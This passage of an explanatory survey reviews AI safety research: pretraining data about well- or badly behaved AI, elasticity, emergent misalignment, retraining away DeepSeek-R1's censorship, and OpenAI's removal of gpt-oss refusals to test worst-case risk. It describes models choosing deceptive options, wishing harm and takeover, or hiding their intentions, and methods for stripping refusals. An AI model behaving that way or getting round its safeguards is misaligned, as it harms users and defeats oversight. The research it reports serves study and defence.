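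$$m = \frac{1 - k}{2}$$

Rates of 45% and 9% correspond to *k* values of 10% and 82%. On this reading, the added documents mainly taught the model which answer people expect from an AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding documents about badly behaved AI at the very end of pretraining raised the rate to 74%, and guessing can't produce a rate above 50% over both orders.

The results on the held-back questions show that the models did more than memorise particular scenarios, but those questions were written by the same model and in the same format as the others. Tice and colleagues accept that the test is simplistic. Their models were too weak for longer tasks with tools, where an AI has to think of the options itself and none is labelled as reporting the problem.

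In a check of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can clearly tell the options apart. But a model that can answer either way on request could also pick the aligned option on a test and behave differently elsewhere.

### What chat training changed

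All four models received the same supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens of conversation, then DPO on more than 250,000 preference pairs. The advantage of the well-behaved-AI documents over unfiltered text shrank from 36 percentage points to about 25, and that of filtering shrank from 14 points to 6.

The model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AI improved so much that it ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the one Li and colleagues gave, that a behavior is easier to train out of a model whose pretraining data contained more of it. The pattern did not hold when they added the same kind of documents only towards the end of pretraining. Those models still chose the misaligned option 42% or 43% of the time after chat training, more often than the unfiltered model.

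It is uncertain how much the added documents would help a developer whose chat training is better. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' chat data mostly covered misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI. OLMo 2 7B, an open-weight model that had none of their special pretraining, scored 8% under the same system prompt.

A developer can add the documents after pretraining. When the researchers trained the finished unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents, it also scored 9% after chat training. That extra stage was about 0.2% of the original pretraining. Anyone else with the weights could add a similar stage. The 74% result came from the same amount of training with documents about bad behavior, but the researchers didn't try this training on a model that had already learned from the good examples.

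### Elasticity

Tice and colleagues had a reason to expect conduct learned in pretraining to last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a tuned model tends to return to its pretraining behavior when someone trains it further, which they call elasticity. If this is right, a developer who wants conduct to last should shape it through the pretraining text.

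Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. With a suitable code, a token that the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 12.5% takes three. Training a model to predict text well is therefore the same as training it to compress text well.

Now suppose one model has to compress two datasets at once, a huge pretraining corpus D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂. If a continuation has probability *p₁* in the first and *p₂* in the second, its probability in the combined data is

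$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2}{|D_1| + |D_2|}$$

where the bars stand for the size of each dataset. The larger dataset dominates. Ji and colleagues then add a third dataset, much smaller than either, to represent later fine-tuning. They show that the model's fit to both original datasets changes, but at very different rates:

$$\frac{\text{change in fit to } D_2}{\text{change in fit to } D_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

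This is true up to a constant factor. Tice and colleagues pretrained on about 550 billion tokens and used about 4 billion for supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of about 140. A disturbance that barely changed the model's fit to its pretraining text would change its fit to the chat data about 140 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare pretraining to the stiffer of two springs joined end to end, which hardly stretches when the pair is pulled, while the weaker spring stretches a lot.

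The proof's weakest step is treating all three datasets as if the model compressed them together. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new data, without any pretraining text to counteract the change. The proof also assumes that the datasets follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

They supported the theory with two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones and vice versa. The later copies imitating earlier ones had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example).

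In the other, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had received more good examples started out better, deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behavior. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the faster decline to a pull back toward the pretrained state, which grows stronger the further tuning has moved the model.

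### 728 million tokens of harmless training

To test whether the effects of their added documents would last, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their chat models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. That is more than twice as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used against the Deep Ignorance models, although this text was harmless. The models still chose misaligned options about as often as they had after chat training, so the added documents kept their benefit. No model returned to its score from the end of pretraining.

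The best test of elasticity is the model whose pretraining data included documents about badly behaved AI. It chose the misaligned option 51% of the time after pretraining and between 21% and 27% after chat training, depending on the system prompt. If further training had moved it back towards its pretrained behaviour, that rate should have risen noticeably. The model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI is a much weaker test. It scored about the same before and after chat training, so a return to its pretrained behaviour would barely change its score.

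Tice and colleagues don't explain why they saw no return, but the most likely reason is their choice of data. Ji and colleagues trained on the opposite of what the model had just learned, whereas Python exercises don't push a model towards or away from deception. The training data may even have helped to keep the models as they were, since the questions came from the last phase of pretraining and the Python from the same collection as the chat data. Alternatively, the models may have drifted in the theory's sense, by fitting the chat data less well, without changing which of two options they preferred.

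The result also can't show that conduct learned in pretraining lasts longer than conduct learned through tuning. The improvements from chat training survived as well, so the test wasn't strong enough to reveal a difference. It also measured choices between described actions, not refusals, which fine-tuning on as few as 100 ordinary examples can remove from a chat model.

### Emergent misalignment

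The models no longer scored well after a different kind of fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers first demonstrated it by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then said it wanted to harm people and take over the world.

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four chat models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, investing or extreme sports. Each kind of advice made all four broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. One model, trained on text about well-behaved AI and then fine-tuned on risky financial advice, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. After the fine-tuning, the models also chose misaligned options much more often on the researchers' own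 test.

A developer therefore can't count on such documents to protect a model from someone who trains it on harmful material, even when that material has nothing to do with AI systems. The documents might still delay the effect of that training. The researchers compared the models after a fixed amount of training, so a model that had changed more slowly but reached the same point by then would have looked the same as the rest.

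Studies disagree on how easily this happens to other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, far more than Tice and colleagues' models. The training data probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since earlier studies found that bad medical advice has a stronger effect than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also used a stricter definition, counting only misalignment beyond what training on secure code caused.

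In these experiments, the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. When misalignment did appear, stopping training just before that point preserved 93% of the new skill on average. A company fine-tuning a model for its own use could avoid much of the problem by testing for misalignment during training and stopping early, but this wouldn't prevent someone who wants a misaligned model from continuing to train it.

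Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that started out better aligned worsened more. This resembles what Ji and colleagues saw, but Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The pattern could also be partly arithmetic, since better-aligned models would have to worsen more if harmful training brings every model to roughly the same level.

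## Political censorship in DeepSeek-R1 and the models derived from it

Some content controls serve a government's political aims instead of preventing harm. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, refuses to discuss many subjects that are sensitive in China, or answers with official statements. People have legitimate reasons to remove this control. A teacher may want a model to explain the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and a company outside China may not want its product to repeat the Chinese government's positions. Retraining has removed nearly all the obvious censorship from R1. But refusals reappeared in a compressed copy of a smaller retrained model, and researchers have hardly tested whether retraining removes subtler omissions.

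### Censorship in the weights and on the server

China delegates much of its censorship to companies. Pan and Xu describe in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* how the government extended this system to chatbots in 2023 with its Interim Measures on generative AI. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires a company whose service could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, by the think tank CEIAS. Regulators have also audited how models answer politically sensitive questions.

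A company can apply these rules in two places. Lin notes that DeepSeek's official app has filters on the server that interrupt or overwrite answers. DeepSeek also trained R1 itself to avoid certain subjects, so downloaded copies censor them even without the filters.

The form of a refusal gives some clue to its source. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) assumes that error messages and identical canned replies come from a separate filter, while refusals in varied wording come from training. But training can also teach a model to repeat a fixed refusal, so running the weights without DeepSeek's filters is a better test.

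### What R1 censors

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the downloadable R1 rather than DeepSeek's chatbot. They used an archive of articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet to draw up 96 categories of sensitive subjects, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Naseh and colleagues first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. Many of the 1,156 prompts in an existing set about sensitive Chinese subjects asked for something harmful, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. The researchers therefore dropped any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe. They gave R1 the rest and kept only those it censored, which left 10,030 prompts in English.

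R1 is a reasoning model, so it normally writes out intermediate steps before its answer, but it skipped them in the censored responses. Only 2.7% of these responses were outright refusals, so a search for refusal phrases would miss nearly all of the censorship. The other 97.3% were set statements favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and that reunification would surely come.

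The 10,030 prompts can't show how often R1 censors English questions, because the researchers chose them for being censored. A question that R1 censored half the time would have an even chance of entering the set, where it would count as always censored. To compare subjects fairly, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign of 1958 to 1962.

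The researchers also translated the original 10,030 prompts into three other languages. R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The Chinese rate suggests that censorship is about as strong in Chinese as in English. The prompts were chosen because R1 censored them in English, so these rates don't show that censorship is strongest in English. The researchers say the lower rates in Korean and Farsi may be because DeepSeek's training covered those languages less.

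DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in developing R1, censored only 13.4% of the same English prompts. The gap between the two models is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's answers, not V3's. Still, V3 responded to most of the questions without a refusal or a set statement, which suggests that DeepSeek restricted how R1 responds more than what it knows. Such controls have usually been easy to undo.

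### What distillation passes on

Developers can build on R1 by altering its weights or by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples. None of the six contains R1's weights, so they could learn its censorship only from those examples.

The six models derived from DeepSeek-R1 seem to have learned very little of its censorship. When Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 prompts, the models censored between 0.15% and 0.30%. Most of these were about Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek's training examples may have included a few censored answers, though the researchers couldn't confirm this.

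A small number of examples can transfer censorship. Naseh and colleagues took a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and added R1's censored answers to questions about Taiwan. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five passes through the combined set, then asked it 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30 censored examples, less than 3% of the training set, the model censored its answers to 95.5% of the new questions. It also became more likely to censor answers about other sensitive Chinese subjects, which none of the added examples had covered.

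Ordinary capability tests would probably not reveal the problem. The model trained with 30 censored examples scored 81.2% on a mathematics test and 43.4% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 84.6% and 41.9% for a model trained without them. However, it began to skip the reasoning steps on some unrelated science questions, which someone reading its full outputs might notice.

With only ten censored examples, the rate was 82%. When the researchers replaced the ten answers with one fixed refusal, it rose to 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn. But in Huang and colleagues' safety-training experiments, models that had learned less varied refusals lost them faster. Naseh and colleagues didn't fine-tune their censored models again, so it is unclear whether the fixed refusal would also be easier to remove.

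### Why studies of the distilled models disagree

Some reports of heavy censorship in distilled models are mistaken. Naseh and colleagues found a high rate of censorship in R1 itself, but Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, attribute that rate to the distilled Qwen models. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, cites the same study as evidence that R1's censorship carries over to its distilled models, but doesn't mention that the rates measured in those models were low.

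Studies also disagree about how much the distilled 70-billion-parameter model censors. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that it refused topics in every category they list as sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and COVID-19. The ordinary Llama model of the same size refused none of them. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of the distilled model's answers (about 15 of 10,030).

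The two groups measured different things. Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. It has the model write six requests about a topic and counts the topic as refused if the model declines to write or answer at least half of them. This method can show which topics trigger refusals, but not how common refusals are in everyday use. Naseh and colleagues used a fixed set of questions, mostly from social media, and measured the share that the model censored.

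This difference probably doesn't explain everything. The fixed set included many questions on the same subjects, so a model that regularly refused to discuss them should have censored its answers to more than about 15 questions. The groups may also have formatted their prompts differently or run the model with different settings. Neither group tried the other's test, so the low rates are good evidence about those questions but don't prove that the distilled models are free of R1's censorship.

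### Perplexity's retrained R1

The best-known attempt to remove the censorship came from Perplexity, an American AI search company. It released its version of R1, called R1 1776, on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 on the prompts and their answers. In a description hosted by Ollama, a site for downloading models, the company says one of its biggest challenges was finding factual answers with valid reasoning steps.

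Perplexity reports in its model card, *R1 1776*, that it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using both people and language models to look for evasive or overly sanitised answers. It also reports that the model did about as well as the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no refusals or set statements.

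The 40,000 prompts are an upper limit on the data needed, because Perplexity did not report how well a smaller set would have worked. Other chat models have lost most of their refusals after training on a hundred examples or fewer. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, so even a short training run takes far more hardware than most individuals have. Lin notes that other groups have removed much of the censorship by editing or compressing the weights instead of retraining on new answers.

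An answer to a censored question can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues also used another method to get the original R1 to answer nearly all the questions, then had GPT-4.1 choose whether its answer or R1 1776's was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time and R1 1776's 42%. In one case, it found that R1 1776 had wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The original R1 therefore still contained much accurate information. The comparison is weaker evidence about completeness, because a judge asked about accuracy may not penalise omissions.

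### Refusals that returned in an 8-bit copy

Perplexity also retrained the distilled 70-billion-parameter model. Rager and colleagues tested this smaller R1 1776 with 16-bit weights and as a quantised copy, which stored weights in 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the 16-bit version would. When the researchers asked the 8-bit copy to explain Tiananmen Square, it skipped its reasoning and refused.

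Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit copy, but its service was running the 8-bit one. A Perplexity engineer confirmed this to the researchers, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Before the fix, customers were using a model advertised as uncensored that still refused some of the questions it had been retrained to answer.

Rounding could partly explain why the refusals came back. Suppose the 8-bit format can store only multiples of 0.01. If retraining moved one weight from 0.301 to 0.304, both values round to 0.30 and the change disappears. If it moved another from 0.304 to 0.307, the rounded value goes from 0.30 to 0.31, so the change becomes more than three times as large. Quantisation therefore erases some of the changes from retraining and enlarges others. Rager and colleagues didn't trace which of these distortions brought the refusals back.

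The result suggests that retraining left much of the censorship in place and added a fairly small change on top, similar to the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in their artificial tasks. It is also some evidence that the distilled model had learned to censor before it was retrained, because ordinary Llama discussed the same topics.

Anyone who removes a control therefore needs to test the exact file that people will use. Perplexity's card for the full-size model lists 12 quantised versions. The finding about the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't show that any of these censor more than the uncompressed model, but tests of the uncompressed weights can't rule it out.

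Someone who removes political censorship may still want a model to refuse dangerous requests. The 8-bit copy refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm. But it had also started refusing political requests again, so its behavior is weak evidence that the 16-bit version kept its other safeguards.

### Omission and slant

Noels and colleagues call refusals and error messages *hard censorship*, and they call answers that leave out or play down something important *soft censorship*. They use both terms whether or not the developer intended the effect.

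To measure soft censorship, the researchers asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures and had another model record the crimes, human rights violations and achievements that each answer mentioned. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid answer mentioned a point, the others counted as omitting it. For example, if all 14 models give valid answers and 12 mention that a general faced accusations of war crimes, the remaining two count as omitting it. If only 11 mention it, the share is 79%, so the remaining three do not count as omitting it.

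By this measure, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them. Counting only refusals would have made it look fairly open. But the measure is crude. Most of the 14 models are Western, so "omission" partly means leaving out what Western models include. Wenxiaoyan also gives shorter answers, which have less room for detail. Enough models agreed on an alleged crime, or on the person's opposition to one, for only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

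Qiu and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing R1's reasoning with its final answers. They asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's API, to comment on 646 topics that China had censored online. R1 returned an error or a blank reply for 12 of them, or 1.9%. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key words.

These rates are far lower than those in *R1dacted*, partly because the studies count different things as censorship. A set statement that Taiwan belongs to China would count for Naseh and colleagues, but not for Qiu and colleagues if it contained the word "Taiwan". R1 also behaved differently in the two studies, producing reasoning for nearly every topic in the audit but skipping it in the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected. The wording of the questions or the way DeepSeek served the model may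 have changed its behaviour.

The audit offers weaker evidence that R1 adopts the language of state media. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers used words such as "transparency" and "objective" less often, and "innovation" and "enhance" more often. The last two are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, but also in many other places. V3 may also have responded by reviewing the reasoning it received, which would explain why its answers so often contained words like "comment", "suggestion" and "improve".

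Pan and Xu give clearer examples of censorship without refusal. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses left out the key facts of the correct answer. The GPT models left out these facts in between 6% and 10% of their responses. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Another answer, about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites. Some false answers may come from gaps in a model's knowledge rather than deliberate control.

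### Whether retraining removes slant

Retraining can remove the crudest slant. Nearly all the censored answers in *R1dacted* were stock statements of the government's position, and R1 1776 gave none. Perplexity also looked for sanitised answers in its own evaluation, but Naseh and colleagues checked R1 1776 only for refusals and stock statements, and Rager and colleagues only for refusals. An answer that described the Tiananmen protests but left out the killings could pass both teams' checks.

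A good test would compare R1, R1 1776 and the quantised copies on subjects outside Perplexity's 300 topics and count the facts each model leaves out. It would also need a reference written by people who know the subjects, since the models may agree only because they were trained on similar text.

Some slant may well remain after retraining. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left Chinese websites with little material on subjects like protests, while government positions appear widely in training data. A model can absorb this pattern in pretraining without any decision by its developer. American models are affected too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Retraining on 300 topics might correct a model's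 answers on those topics but leave a broader slant in place.

Perplexity also had to decide which answers counted as factual, so R1 1776 reflects its choices as well as DeepSeek's.

### Current models and other countries

Newer Chinese models still treat Chinese politics differently. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and ByteDance's Doubao alongside four American models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, varying only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

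| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the gap between the columns. For instance, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in a Chinese city.

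The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse when a request involved organising other people. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise support for the government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress content that could lead people to act together. However, the models restricted criticism more than those censors did, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

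In 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, the models avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. They might direct the user to official channels or give heavily qualified advice. A test that counts only refusals would therefore make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

Liu and colleagues can't say how much of this censorship is in the weights, because they tested the large models through online services and counted blocks by those services as refusals. They also tested two small open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, which together refused 36.8% of requests set in China and 22.2% of those set abroad. Because these rates combine the two models, they don't show how much of the gap comes from the Chinese one.

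The developer's country is only a rough guide to how much a model refuses. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful ones, and found no statistically clear evidence that Chinese models were especially strict about politics overall. The estimated difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models' refusal rates in Chinese ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan. The ChatGLM version they tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which fits the idea that regulation increased censorship. But its low rate could also reflect its origin in an academic group, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown a cause.

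The results of narrower studies can depend heavily on who sets the standard. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both languages, while GPT-5.2 passed all ten. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, so the score measures agreement with one side of a dispute as well as censorship.

Noels and colleagues found similar patterns in models from other countries. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. With Google's default safety filters on, Gemini refused more than any other Western model, especially when asked about politicians from the United States and other developed countries. Many of its refusals were error messages, and a version with most filters turned off produced far fewer.

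## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model as if its controls had already been removed

Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to drop its refusals within weeks of the model's release. OpenAI assumed that outsiders would do the same to its own open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025. Before release, it therefore removed the larger model's refusals, trained copies further in biology and cybersecurity, and used the results in deciding whether to publish the weights. The altered copies did not reach OpenAI's danger threshold and were not much more capable than open models already available. That conclusion depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker. Few other developers have published a similar test.

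### What OpenAI filtered and tuned

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not describe how its filters work. Casper and colleagues complain more generally that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered and how much compute the filtering used, which makes it hard to compare filters.

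The halving seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data wasn't halved. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of filtering that didn't work, but Wallace and colleagues describe the halving, not the filter, as the difference between the two models. Halving is a weak treatment. If a tenfold cut in the data on a subject raised a model's loss on it by 10%, halving the data would raise the loss by only about 3%. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the Deep Ignorance experiments, which removed nearly all the text on their subject.

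After pretraining, OpenAI trained the models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests, resist jailbreaks, and put deployers' instructions above users'. It didn't train the models' written reasoning to look safe, because earlier research had found that models trained this way can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving.

The released gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses to 98% to 99% of requests that used known jailbreaks. On a harder set of realistic conversations, it responded safely to 69% of requests about non-violent crime. It kept its deployer's instructions secret 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini.

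### The simulated attacker

Developers had often estimated the risk of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests only the published version. They proposed malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer tries to train the model to be as dangerous as possible and then measures the result.

OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. That last condition probably reflects a lack of expertise more than a lack of money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would cost $8.4 million at $4 an hour, also a seven-figure sum.

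The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general benchmarks held up, much as in other chat models. They then trained separate copies for biology and cybersecurity, using the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

OpenAI fixed a large budget and measured how high the score went. The study shows that refusals can be removed, but OpenAI left estimates of an attacker's fine-tuning costs to later work.

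### Biology

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI used indirect ones and compared the scores with those of human experts.

| Test | Human score for comparison | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
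| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, the same for unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

On the first test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. The model already knew the answers or could look them up, so the score of zero measured only its willingness to answer.

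The researchers also compared the altered model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below High. In the paper's internal tests, altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on everything else, which suggested that it was below High too.

This argument depends on the judgement about o3 being correct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study before release and notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA (METR, 2025). The case that both models were below High therefore relied heavily on their difficulty in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which ProtocolQA tests.

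### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. This measure is generous, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would be credited with solving a puzzle 46% of the time.

The training made little difference. The copy's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and was three percentage points below o3's. No model OpenAI tested, including the copy, could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help.

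Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. Most failures were general ones, such as mismanaging time, struggling with tools or giving up too early, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training in the skills needed to avoid them.

Other ways of improving the model's performance added four points at most. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

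### From scores to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered models were below High in both fields. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much biological capability beyond that of existing open models. It first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which came out during the tests. On most tests, at least one of the three scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do.

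The evidence for this second conclusion is mixed. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the altered gpt-oss clearly outperformed the other open models. But OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other models or give them a browser, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

Timing also mattered, because the same weights would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had made its decision a little earlier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found altered gpt-oss three to five points better on average than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio had finished before the two newer models appeared, and OpenAI relied on its own follow-up tests to show that those models had caught up.

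Wallace and colleagues recognise a problem with judging a release by what it adds. If every developer accepted a model that scored up to two points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the best open score by 20 points without any of them breaking the rule. The researchers therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning methods. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in lab procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose answers aren't available online.

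METR's main remaining objection is that OpenAI hasn't published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it makes such decisions through "a holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, its reasoning or how it had registered them. Altered gpt-oss scored below experts on two tests, but readers can't tell which scores would have stopped the release.

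One reviewer suggested that OpenAI drop ProtocolQA because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. Much of the case depended on that kind of test, so dropping it could have changed the conclusion.

Another suggestion was to measure what someone could do with a closed model and an open one together, using the open model wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI declined because its test questions are mostly harmless and closed models seldom refuse them, so it would learn little from the combined score. That is a fair point about those questions, but it means OpenAI did not measure the combined risk.

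METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### How the conclusion can date

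A test done in August 2025 has to cover everything people might later do with the weights. OpenAI's training methods were very strong for the time, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and didn't cover all the necessary skills. They also didn't try giving the model the documents that the filter had removed, an attack that partly restored the missing knowledge in the Deep Ignorance models. They think this attack might add to what reinforcement learning achieved. METR points out that the study also excluded better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

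The tools may improve too. OpenAI gave the model a basic browser and a terminal. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which models did better with software that keeps track of a task and divides it among several copies of the model. In cybersecurity, where the model mostly failed through poor organisation, such software could matter more than further training. The few extra techniques OpenAI tried didn't help much, though, so it is unclear how much this model would gain from better software.

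The comparison with other models also goes out of date, though less obviously. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which beat all the expert scores on SecureBio's fixed biology tests. Being worse than o3 therefore no longer means being well behind the best models, but this doesn't make gpt-oss more dangerous. As better open models appear, gpt-oss adds less to what an attacker could otherwise get. The greater risk is to later decisions, because each new open model raises the baseline against which developers judge the next one.

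OpenAI can't withdraw the weights, but repeating the test with newer methods could show whether defenders need to prepare for more than the company expected in 2025.

### Comparable tests in 2026

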